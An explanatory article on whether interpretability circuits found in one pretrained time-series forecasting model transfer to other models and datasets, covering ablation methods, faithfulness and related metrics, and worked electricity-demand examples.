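# Whether circuits found in one pretrained forecasting model transfer to other models and datasets

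## What is a circuit in a forecasting model, and what would count as transfer?

A pretrained forecaster is a neural network trained on a very large collection of time series, such as electricity demand, web traffic or retail sales. Without further training, it can predict how a series from outside that collection will continue. Researchers also call these networks time-series foundation models. Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM, Datadog's Toto and Salesforce's Moirai are among the best known. All four are transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models.

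Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained network produce its outputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) likens it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers often look for a circuit, which is a small set of the network's parts and the connections between them that is enough to produce one behaviour. They find it by experimenting on one network with one set of inputs, so they still have to test whether the same circuit exists in other networks or works on other inputs. The field calls this question universality. If circuits recur, as Rai and colleagues point out, work on small models carries over to large ones that nobody has examined; otherwise, every model needs its own investigation.

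A forecasting model might receive three weeks of hourly electricity demand for a town, with a peak at about six every evening. It predicts each coming hour by copying the value from 24 hours earlier. This behaviour is simple enough to trace through the whole network.

### How a transformer turns a series into a forecast

A transformer processes a sequence of units called tokens, so the designers of a forecaster must decide what a token is. Chronos makes each value a token by scaling the series and then rounding each value to an entry in a fixed vocabulary, similar to a language model's list of word pieces (*Chronos*, 2024). Most other forecasters use patches, which are runs of consecutive values combined into one token. A few treat a whole variable as a token. Three weeks of hourly demand (504 values) become 504 tokens in Chronos but 16 in a model with patches of 32 values.

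The network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward (MLP) block, and both work by addition:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, while $a_i^l$ and $f_i^l$ are the contributions of the attention block and the MLP block. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because the blocks add to it rather than overwrite it, a part in layer 9 can directly use what a part in layer 2 wrote, even if the layers in between are not involved.

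Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work side by side, and each head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the current position, plus a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$ for each position open to it. The head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors:

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

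where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Positions whose keys match the query best count for most. Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, point out that if all keys have the same magnitude, this formula is a classical statistical method, Gaussian kernel regression, which predicts by averaging past observations according to their similarity to the present. (They also call the equal-magnitude assumption unrealistic unless the model normalizes its keys.) Copying is the extreme case, in which one past position receives nearly all the weight. In a forecaster with one token per hour, a single head could do most of the work of the daily cycle. At the last observed hour it would put its weight on the token 23 positions back, which holds the demand exactly 24 hours before the hour to be forecast, and add that information to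 the residual stream. An MLP block moves nothing between positions. It transforms the vector at each position separately.

An output layer turns the final vectors into a forecast. Chronos computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, samples an entry, appends it to the series and repeats. Patch-based models usually produce many future values at once, often as quantiles, which are levels the true value should fall below with a stated probability.

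Transformers also differ in which positions a head can attend to. In an encoder, every position can attend to the whole context, while in a decoder each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. An encoder-decoder uses an encoder for the context and a decoder for the forecast, and adds cross-attention heads that let forecast positions attend to the context.

### The main forecasters and their current versions

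Bao and colleagues described the designs of five forecasters before removing parts of them. Interpretability researchers have also studied MOMENT, which Goswami and colleagues introduced in 2024. The designs of these models and the newer versions compare as follows.

| Model | Tokens | Layout | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | Single values, rounded to a vocabulary | Encoder-decoder | Classify the next value (cross-entropy) |
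| Chronos-Bolt | Patches of 16 | Encoder-decoder | Quantiles of future values |
| Chronos-2 | Patches | Encoder only | Quantiles of future values |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Patches of 32 | Decoder only | Next patch (squared error for the family; 2.5 also outputs nine quantiles) |
| Moirai 1.1 | Patches of several sizes | Masked encoder | Fill in hidden patches (mixture distribution) |
| Moirai 2.0 | Patches of one size | Decoder only | Predict several patches ahead |
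| Toto 1.0 | Patches of 64 | Decoder only | Next patch (Student-t mixture) |
| Toto 2.0 | Patches of 32 | Decoder only | Fill in hidden patches (quantiles) |
| MOMENT | Patches | Encoder only | Fill in hidden patches (squared error) |

The sources disagree on the patch length of Toto 1.0. Bao and colleagues list it as 32, while Datadog's own researchers, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026), in *Toto 2.0*, give 64 for the first version and 32 for the second. The developers' figure is more likely to be correct.

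Transfer matters even to someone who cares about only one product line, because a circuit found in last year's version of a model may not exist in this year's. All five models that Bao and colleagues studied now have successors. TS-Arena, a leaderboard for forecasters, dates Chronos-2 to October 2025 and Moirai 2.0 to November 2025. Toto 2.0 followed in June 2026, and Google released a successor to TimesFM 2.5 at the end of August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, describe that successor as their first model to forecast several related series jointly. Other successors changed architecture. Chronos-2 dropped the decoder, while Salesforce's *Moirai 2.0* announcement reports a switch from a masked encoder to a decoder, on the grounds that a decoder suits step-by-step forecasting and is easier to scale. Chronos-2 can also use a longer context. Hugging Face's *Chronos-2* page gives a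 maximum of 8,192 values, up from 512 in the original, which for hourly data is an increase from three weeks to eleven months.

Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3 have become similar in design. Both cut series into patches of 32 time steps, alternate between attention over time and attention across series, predict the whole forecast in one pass by filling in masked placeholders, and output nine quantiles. Two companies trained them separately on different data, so they are a good pair for testing whether a similar design is enough to produce similar circuits.

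### Components, circuits and mechanisms

A component is a part of a transformer that a researcher can switch off or replace on its own, usually an attention head or an MLP block. Researchers ablate a component, or switch it off, by replacing its output with zeros, its average output over many inputs, or its output on another input. They then measure how much worse the forecast becomes.

The choice of replacement matters. The later layers may never have received an all-zero contribution in training, so a bad forecast after zero ablation could reflect an unfamiliar input rather than the loss of anything useful. Averages are safer but can also be unfamiliar. If a component's outputs all lie on a circle, for example, their average is the centre, where no real output falls. Rai and colleagues, who take this example from earlier work, describe a remedy, which is to use the component's output on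 another real input.

Ablation shows whether the model needs a component. Activation patching can show whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, using three runs of the model. In the electricity example, the clean run uses the recorded series. The corrupted run uses the same series with yesterday's evening peak flattened, so that the forecast for tonight is flat too. In the last run, the researcher supplies the flattened series again but replaces one component's output with its output from the clean run. If the evening peak returns to the forecast, that component carries enough information about yesterday evening to restore it. Path patching, a finer version, passes the replaced output to only one later component, and so tests a single connection.

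With enough such experiments, a researcher can draw up a circuit, which is a list of named components and the connections between them. A mechanism is the procedure that the circuit carries out, stated without naming any components. For example, "repeat the value from 24 hours ago" is a mechanism that many different circuits could implement.

The reverse also happens, since one behaviour can come from different mechanisms. A forecaster might continue the daily cycle with a fixed lag, always copying from 24 steps back. Or it might use context parroting, the name that Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, give to a strategy they observed in the forecasts of Chronos. They also wrote the strategy out as a short algorithm:

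1. Take the last $D$ values of the series.
2. Compare them with every earlier stretch of $D$ values, leaving out the most recent ones, and measure the Euclidean distance to each.
3. Pick the closest stretch.
4. Copy whatever followed it as the forecast, and repeat the copied part if the forecast has to be longer.

This procedure does not depend on a daily cycle. On 135 simulated chaotic systems, it forecast more accurately than the pretrained forecasters it was compared with, including Chronos.

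Zhang and Gilpin compare context parroting to a well-known circuit in language models, which is built around induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, if a text repeats a rare surname that the model splits into pieces, the induction head makes the second piece more likely once the first has reappeared. To find the right place, it uses the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records the preceding token at each position. Context parroting matches several consecutive tokens instead of one, and Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads in combination could produce it. This is an argument from analogy, and showing that copied forecasts come from such heads would take experiments on the components themselves.

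On hourly data with a perfectly regular daily cycle, copying from a fixed lag of 24 steps and context parroting give identical forecasts, so testing on such data cannot distinguish them. If the town's meters instead reported every half hour, 24 steps back would be only 12 hours earlier, and a model that relied on the fixed lag would forecast the evening peak for six in the morning. Context parroting would find the match 48 steps back and forecast the peak at the right time.

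### The same circuit on new data

The simplest transfer claim involves the same model and different data. For example, a researcher might find a circuit on electricity demand and test whether the same components also produce the forecast for road traffic, or for electricity demand at half-hourly intervals. Because the model's weights have not changed, the researcher knows which components to test.

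To find out whether a circuit has transferred, a researcher has to test the circuit itself on the new data, not only the model that contains it. The model may forecast half-hourly demand well using other components while the old circuit contributes nothing.

### Why "head 5 in layer 7" means nothing in a second model

A head's layer and number do not tell us what the head in the same position does in another model, even when the two models have the same layout. Four of the five forecasters in Bao and colleagues' study (Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, Toto 1.0 and Moirai 1.1) have 12 layers with 12 heads each in the sizes used. If head 5 in layer 7 of Toto copies yesterday's value, head 5 in layer 7 of Moirai may do something else.

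There is no reason to. The output of an attention block is a sum over its heads,

$$a = \sum_{n=1}^{12} O^{n} W_O^{n}$$

where $O^n$ is the output of head $n$ and $W_O^n$ is the matrix that carries it into the residual stream. The order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. Anyone could exchange heads 5 and 9, along with their matrices, and the model would give exactly the same forecasts. Twelve heads allow about 479 million orderings in each layer, all of them equivalent, and the random numbers at the start of training settle which one the model ends up with. If a second training run also happened to produce one copying head in layer 7, it would be head 5 about one time in twelve. This holds even for two copies of Toto that differ only in their random seed. In Chronos the label is not even unique, because each decoder layer has one set of heads for self-attention and another for cross-attention.

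Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that layer numbers are less arbitrary than head numbers, because layers run in a fixed order and what a layer can compute depends on the output of earlier layers. Head numbers can also keep their meaning when one model is trained from another's weights. For example, Datadog fine-tuned a version of its largest Toto 2.0 model, and it makes sense to compare the same head in both because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. Comparing heads between models that started from separate random weights requires some other basis.

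### Trott's axes of correspondence

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), cognitive scientist Sean Trott proposes five such bases. He borrows the idea from neuroscience, where researchers compare cells across brains by their function, connections or development, although no two brains match cell for cell. He wrote about language models, but the bases apply to forecasting models with little change. He does not regard the list as complete or the bases as equally important.

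The functional axis concerns whether components in both models meet the same functional definition, wherever they are. Trott treats this as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. For the daily cycle, the claim would be that Toto and Moirai each have heads that copy the value from 24 hours earlier, and that ablating those heads damages the cycle in both. The result depends heavily on how strict the definition is. A loose one, such as "copies yesterday's value", covers both a fixed-lag head and a parroting head, which behave differently when the sampling interval changes. A stricter definition may not be usable in every model. The standard test for induction heads feeds the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, and Bao and colleagues ran it only on Chronos, because the other models in their study use patches and have no vocabulary to draw random tokens from.

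The positional axis concerns depth. Trott separates absolute position (always layer 7) from relative position (always a little past the middle), which matters when models have different numbers of layers. Layer 7 is 58% of the way through Toto 1.0's 12 layers but only 35% of the way through TimesFM 2.5's 20, where the matching relative depth would be around layer 12. Finding the copying head in layer 12 of TimesFM would be evidence for relative position and against absolute position.

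On the relational axis, circuits match if their components interact in similar ways. A parroting circuit built like an induction circuit would have one head that records the preceding value at each position and a head in a later layer that uses this record to find a match. A fixed-lag circuit needs only information about position. A relational comparison could therefore distinguish two circuits that count as the same under a loose functional definition. Path patching is the obvious tool for this comparison.

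The developmental axis is about when a component emerges in training. Trott cites evidence that several specialized circuits in language models begin to form after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens. The equivalent claim for forecasters would be that copying heads appear after a similar amount of data in each model. Checking this requires copies of the models saved during training and a common unit for measuring data. The larger Toto 2.0 models trained on about 5 trillion data points, or some 160 billion patches, and copying heads in two models could appear after similar numbers of points but different numbers of patches.

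Trott's configurational axis is the least developed. It covers the possibility that components with the same function occupy a similar region of weight space or share some geometric structure. Separately trained models do not share a coordinate system and may not even have vectors of the same length, so comparing them requires quantities that do not depend on the coordinates. One candidate is the stable rank that Bao and colleagues compute for each head, which measures whether a few directions dominate the matrix that matches queries to keys. For the daily cycle, one could test whether copying heads have a low stable rank in every forecaster.

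A circuit can match on some axes and not on others. According to Trott, induction heads in language models match well on four axes: they meet the same definition in models of various sizes, emerge at similar points in training, depend on previous-token heads, and tend to sit at similar relative depths. He knows of no work on the configurational axis. In his own experiment on simpler heads that attend to the previous token, timing agreed much more closely than position.

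### When only the mechanism is shared

The weakest claim of transfer is only that two forecasting models follow the same procedure. They may do so with entirely different components, which is a realistic possibility because models can tokenize their inputs differently.

A model with patches of 32 hours could forecast the daily cycle for the next 32 hours from its latest patch alone, by copying the patch's last 24 values in order and then repeating the first eight of them. This rearrangement is the same each time, so an MLP block or the output layer could do it without attention to earlier patches. With patches of 16 hours, as in Chronos-Bolt, a day covers one and a half patches, so some component would have to bring information over from an earlier token. Chronos has one token per hour, so an attention head has to fetch yesterday's value from 24 tokens before the one being forecast.

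All of these models would forecast today by repeating yesterday. A researcher who looked for the Chronos circuit in the model with 32-hour patches might find no copying head. In that case, the functional claim about heads would be false, and so would the positional and relational claims that build on it. Knowing the shared mechanism would still help predict what the models do. If yesterday's data contained a power cut, one could expect each model to forecast another one today. But that knowledge would not be enough to identify which component to switch off to prevent that forecast.

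## How can one measure whether a circuit has transferred?

Suppose a researcher has found the circuit that produces the daily cycle in Toto's forecasts of electricity demand, and wants to know whether it also produces the model's forecasts of road traffic. The most direct test is to keep the circuit, ablate everything else and measure how much of the traffic forecast remains. The researcher could also search for a circuit using the traffic data and compare the two circuits' components, or examine what the network's activations contain. These tests support different claims and can give opposite answers about the same pair of circuits.

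### Faithfulness

The usual score for the direct test is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits in language models, define it as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures performance on the task, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and a circuit that recovers nothing scores 0. Scores can fall outside this range. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that $f$ exceeds 1 when the circuit outperforms the full model and is negative when the circuit does worse than no circuit at all.

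High faithfulness is evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour on those inputs, but not that the model needs the circuit, since other components might produce the same behaviour. To test whether the model needs it, the researcher has to ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model.

In *MIB*, $m$ is the difference between two logits, the raw scores a language model gives to candidate tokens. One is for the correct answer, and the other is for the answer that would be correct if the input were slightly altered. Most forecasters output numbers rather than token scores, so for them $m$ has to be some measure of the forecast.

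### Measures of forecast error

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the error of a forecast by the error of a very simple one. For a history $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and a forecast $\hat y$ of the next $H$ values,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |y_{T+h} - \hat y_{T+h}|}{\frac{1}{T-s}\sum_{t=s+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-s}|}$$

The denominator of MASE is the average error, over the history, of repeating the value from $s$ steps earlier. For hourly data with a daily cycle, $s$ is 24. Because the units cancel, a researcher can average MASE over series in megawatts and series in cars per hour. A daily copying circuit produces the same simple forecast that the denominator uses, so a circuit that copies yesterday perfectly will score about 1, not 0. If a series barely changes from one day to the next, the denominator is close to zero and a small error gives a very large MASE.

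MASE uses one number for each future hour. Many forecasters output a whole distribution, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers all of it:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\big)^2 \, dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, and the bracketed term is 1 when $z$ is at least the true value and 0 otherwise. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is the absolute error. If an ablation doubles the spread of a forecast whose median is exactly right, the CRPS doubles but the MASE of the median does not change. A circuit could therefore transfer well on MASE and poorly on CRPS if it carries the daily cycle but not the model's uncertainty.

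A rank distance leaves out the true values and compares the ablated forecast with the original one. A simple version is one minus Spearman's rank correlation. The researcher ranks the $H$ values of each forecast from lowest to highest, giving ranks $r_h$ and $r'_h$, and (if there are no ties) computes

$$d = \frac{6\sum_{h=1}^{H} (r_h - r'_h)^2}{H(H^2-1)}$$

Rank distance is 0 if both forecasts rise and fall in the same order, about 1 if their orders are unrelated, and 2 if one is the reverse of the other. For a smooth daily cycle, moving the peak by 12 hours gives a distance near 2. Shrinking the peak to a tenth of its height gives 0, even though the resulting forecast would be useless for planning power supply. Rank distance is therefore good evidence about timing but not about size. A large distance could even mean that the ablation improved the forecast.

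### The same added error can give very different faithfulness

The following MASE values are invented. A researcher finds a circuit on dataset A and tests it on datasets A and B.

| Dataset | Full model | Everything ablated | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.96 | (0.96 − 1.60) / (0.80 − 1.60) = 0.80 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.05 | (1.05 − 1.10) / (0.90 − 1.10) = 0.25 |

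(A lower MASE is better, but the formula still works because the numerator and denominator are both negative.)

Faithfulness drops from 0.80 on A to 0.25 on B, which suggests that the circuit fails to transfer, but using the circuit alone adds almost the same error on both datasets (0.16 on A and 0.15 on B). Faithfulness drops because its denominator is smaller on B. Ablating the whole model adds 0.80 to the error on A and only 0.20 on B, perhaps because the series in B are so erratic that no forecast is much good. The similar added errors don't show that the circuit works equally well on both datasets, since on B it recovers only a quarter of what the model contributes. A paper that reports $f$ should therefore report all three errors too.

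A small denominator also magnifies noise. If the circuit's MASE is off by 0.02, faithfulness changes by 0.025 on A but by 0.10 on B. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks faithfulness as invalid when the denominator is close to zero or has the wrong sign.

The order of averaging matters for the same reason. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested a circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary". Its discoverers had averaged performance over all prompts before taking the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores, and a few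 prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A benchmark of thousands of series would have the same problem, because some series will be nearly unpredictable.

### Clean and corrupted series

$m(\varnothing)$ depends on what replaces the ablated outputs. Circuit studies often take the replacements from a corrupted input, such as the demand series with its evening peak flattened. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for a copying task in Pythia, a family of open language models. The clean input was five random tokens, a target token, ten other tokens and then the first five again. The model should then produce the target. In the corrupted input, they replaced only the second copy of the five tokens with random ones, so it no longer matched the first.

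One could corrupt a three-week series of hourly demand by moving its last 12 hours to the front. The new series has the same 504 values, so a model that rescales each series by its average size will rescale both by the same factor. If the clean series ends at midnight, the corrupted one ends at noon, so the 6 p.m. peak should come 18 hours into the clean forecast but 6 hours into the corrupted one. The forecast at hour 18 minus the forecast at hour 6 could then serve as $m$, as the logit difference does for language models. It should be positive for the clean series and negative for the corrupted one.

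Another option is to replace only the last six hours with six hours from an unrelated series. This would disrupt context parroting, which uses the latest values to find a match. It would not disrupt a fixed lag of 24 hours for the first 18 hours of the forecast, because those hours copy values older than the replaced ones. If the model relied on the fixed lag, its clean and corrupted forecasts for those hours would be almost the same, so an experiment comparing them could not find the fixed-lag circuit. This is an example of Mueller and colleagues' point about language models that the choice of corrupted input largely defines the task.

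Shuffling all 504 values would be a poor choice because it removes the trend and the smoothness of the series as well as the daily cycle. The circuit would then have to include the components that handle all three.

The two inputs must also have the same number of tokens and the same target position because, as Seth and colleagues explain, common search methods subtract activations position by position. Their software discards pairs that do not meet these conditions. Series of equal length meet them within one forecaster, but the same corruption can change a different number of tokens in another. Replacing six hours changes six tokens in Chronos, but it may change only one in a model with 32-hour patches, and that token also contains 26 hours that the researcher did not replace.

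### Different kinds of ablation can give different circuits

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes. Mean ablation and resample ablation (which uses the component's output on another input) remove only what varies between inputs. If a component has the same output on every input, its mean output and its resampled output equal the original, so these two ablations have no effect.

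Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation can change which connections belong to a circuit, using a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program. At each position, the program computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the network carries only positional information to an attention head. This connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact because positions are the same in every input. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods that used resample ablation, and all three appeared to fail when graded against the zero-ablation circuit but were perfect when graded against the resample-ablation circuit.

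The same could easily happen with a forecaster that copies from a fixed lag, such as 24 hours. Its copying head relies on information about which token is 24 hours back, and a component that supplies only this positional information gives the same output for any two series of equal length. Resample ablation would therefore leave that component out of the circuit, while zero ablation on the same model and data would include it. Anyone comparing the two circuits might mistakenly conclude that the mechanisms differ.

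The way the ablation is done can also have a large effect on scores in ordinary models. The original paper reported that the GPT-2 circuit about John and Mary recovered 87% of the model's performance. Miller and colleagues varied the type of ablation (mean or resample), what was ablated (whole components or single connections), and the token positions (all or selected). Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

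A transfer test has to use the same kind of ablation on both datasets. With mean ablation, the choice of data to average over also matters. Activations averaged over electricity demand may differ from those the later layers normally receive when the model processes road traffic, so the forecast could fail even if the circuit works. Averaging over the target data avoids this.

### Faithfulness over many circuit sizes

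A larger circuit is usually more faithful, and the whole model scores 1 by definition. Circuits of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. Most search methods give each component or connection an importance score, and the researcher chooses a cutoff. *MIB* removes this choice with the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size:

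$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk$$

Here $C_k$ contains the top-ranked fraction $k$ of the model's connections. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ at ten values of $k$ from 0.1% to 100% and join the points with straight lines.

CPR can test whether a ranking found on one dataset also puts the right parts first on another. It barely reflects how well very small circuits perform, because sizes up to 5% cover only a twentieth of the horizontal axis. For example, if one ranking goes from no recovery to full recovery between 2% and 5%, and another between 5% and 10%, their CPRs are about 0.97 and 0.93.

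A useless ranking can still have a CPR of 0.25. The last two circuit sizes are 50% and 100%, so if a ranking recovers nothing until it includes the whole model, the straight line between these two points encloses an area of 0.25. This probably explains why the random baseline in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) scored 0.25 on all six tasks. A CPR of 0.28 is therefore barely better than chance.

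Some components work against the correct answer, and leaving them out can push $f$ above 1. That raises CPR, although the circuit has become a worse description of the model. *MIB* pairs CPR with the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), the area between the faithfulness curve and 1:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CMD is 0 for a perfect match, and deviations in either direction increase it. It is suited to testing whether a circuit reproduces what the model does, including its mistakes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalize a method for correctly finding strong components that work against the answer. The method includes these components in even the smallest circuits, where they lower $f$ and so increase CMD.

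### Transfer shortfall

The invented example with datasets A and B lacked a comparison. A faithfulness of 0.25 on B might be poor, or it might be about as good as any circuit of that size can do. The transfer shortfall, which Rai and colleagues use to compare versions of a task, supplies the comparison:

$$\Delta_{A \to B} = f(C_B, B) - f(C_A, B)$$

To measure transfer, a researcher can find a circuit $C_A$ on A and a circuit $C_B$ of the same size on B, then test both on B. The shortfall is $C_B$'s faithfulness on B minus $C_A$'s. Suppose $C_A$ has a faithfulness of 0.80 on A and 0.25 on B. If $C_B$ scores 0.30, the shortfall is only 0.05, and most of the drop in $C_A$'s faithfulness came from the data. If $C_B$ scores 0.90, the shortfall is 0.65, and $C_A$ has failed to transfer. Seth and colleagues propose dividing the circuit's faithfulness on the target by its faithfulness on the source.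 This ratio is 0.25/0.80, or about 0.31, in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

Rai and colleagues count a transfer as failed only if the shortfall is larger than the noise, which they estimate by repeatedly resampling the test examples. They also run every test in both directions, since a circuit from A may work on B even if the circuit from B does not work on A.

A small shortfall doesn't establish that a circuit has transferred, because both circuits might score poorly. If they score 0.25 and 0.30, for example, the shortfall is only 0.05, but neither circuit explains much of the model's behaviour on B.

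Even a circuit that is highly faithful on both datasets may not be one shared mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in the language model Llama 3.1 8B using an equal mixture of two tasks, addition and recalling which object was in which box. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the combined circuit's connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 28% in both. A forecasting benchmark that mixes hourly demand with chaotic systems might likewise produce a circuit containing a fixed-lag part and a parroting part. That circuit would work on both kinds of data even though neither mechanism had transferred from one to the other.

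### The matched-random control

Ablating a circuit of five heads may ruin a forecast only because the model cannot lose any five heads. Researchers can test for this with a matched-random control, in which they repeatedly ablate five randomly chosen heads in the same layers as the circuit and compare the damage. They match the layers because later layers build on the output of earlier ones, so losing five heads in layer 1 may do more harm than losing five elsewhere. If ablating the circuit does much more damage than ablating the random sets, researchers can claim that these particular heads matter. A transfer claim requires running the control again on the target data.

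Seth and colleagues express the comparison as a z-score, which is how far the circuit's result is from the random average, measured in standard deviations of the random results. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all 100. They did not match the random sets to the circuits by layer.

This kind of control is easy to beat when the test keeps the circuit and ablates the rest, because information has to travel from input to output along an unbroken path. If a researcher keeps 50 connections at random out of 1,000, the chance of keeping all of a given three-connection path is about 1 in 8,500, so most random sets carry no information to the output. Beating them shows that the circuit is connected to the output and has some effect. Showing that it is specific to the daily cycle requires a stricter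 comparison, such as a circuit of equal size for some other behaviour.

### Jaccard overlap

Jaccard overlap compares the parts of two circuits without running either of them. It is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{c}{n_1 + n_2 - c}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two circuits and $c$ is the number of parts they share. Subtracting $c$ in the denominator avoids counting the shared parts twice.

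In a hypothetical network with 1,000 connections, two circuits of 50 connections each have 20 in common. Together they contain 80 different connections, so their overlap is 20/80 = 0.25. Two random circuits of that size would share only 2.5 connections on average, for an overlap of about 2.5/97.5, or 0.026. Even an overlap of 0.25 is therefore roughly ten times what chance would give, which supports the claim that the two searches found some of the same parts.

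The overlap expected by chance increases with circuit size. If both circuits contain a share $p$ of all connections, it is about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.026 for circuits with 5% of the connections and 0.18 for circuits with 31%. Overlap also hides differences in size. If a circuit of 50 connections lies entirely inside one of 200, their overlap is only 50/200, or 0.25. Reporting the share of each circuit that appears in the other would show this containment.

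An overlap of 1 is not a realistic target. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, circuits from repeated searches on the same kind of input had an average overlap of 0.385. Circuits found by two different search methods in the same models and on the same inputs had overlaps between 0.28 and 0.60. An overlap of 0.25 between electricity and traffic circuits should therefore be judged against the overlap between circuits from two searches on electricity.

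Jaccard overlap between two separately trained models is undefined until the researcher matches the components of one to those of the other. Some researchers learn this matching from data, and the overlap then partly measures how good the matching is.

### Why overlap and faithfulness can disagree

Two circuits can share few connections and still work equally well. In a transformer, the same information can often reach the output by several routes. A search that removes connections one at a time may keep any one of these routes, and a slightly different sample of inputs can change which one it keeps. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the search three times on Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of a circuit's connections appeared every time. Across their five models, however, circuits were about as accurate on test data from another run as on test data from their own, with average ratios between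 0.99 and 1.02. Their tests could also detect a real difference. When they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on separate groups of components, the circuits differed in both structure and function.

High overlap can also come with low faithfulness. Suppose two circuits of 50 connections share 49, for an overlap of 49/51, or 0.96. If the connection missing from the second circuit is the only one from the copying head to the output, that circuit's faithfulness will be near zero. So when overlap and faithfulness conflict, faithfulness is the better evidence of whether the circuit works on the new data. Overlap is still useful for deciding whether the same components are worth examining.

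Some ways of running the faithfulness test can hide the conflict. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this looser test with one that keeps only the selected connections. For the set of connections common to all their input types, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under the looser test, and the gap was largest in the largest model. A forecasting model's circuit could therefore pass the looser test on traffic data because of connections outside the circuit.

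### Similar activations and linear probes

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two networks, or two layers, arrange the same inputs in a similar way. The researcher runs $n$ series through both and stores the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per series, after subtracting the mean of each column. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

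where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by a constant does not change it, and the two matrices can have different numbers of columns, so CKA can compare models that have no components in common.

The properties that vary most dominate the CKA score. Suppose two forecasters each represent two uncorrelated properties of a series. Both represent its average level, with a standard deviation of 3. The first also represents the time of the daily peak, and the second represents the size of the last jump, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their CKA is 81/82, or 0.99, although only the first has any information about the peak. Even when two models do represent the same property, that does not show that either model uses it.

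*Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues, 2024) identified blocks of layers with similar representations and used them to decide which layers to prune. Similarity suggests which layers may be redundant, but only removing them shows whether the forecast depends on them. Bayat Makou and colleagues also followed CKA with an intervention. Activations in their circuits were very similar to those in the full models, with a median CKA of at least 0.93. They then copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time. The copying result, unlike the CKA, supports the claim that the models use these activations.

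A linear probe is a linear model that a researcher trains to predict some property of a series, such as its period (the length of its cycle), from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new series, the activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But later layers may ignore the direction that the probe reads, so the network may not use the information. Even a network with random weights may retain enough of its input for a probe to read the period, so a probe on an untrained copy of the model is a useful control. Successful probes in two forecasters would show that both retain the period, but it may be that only one uses it to forecast.

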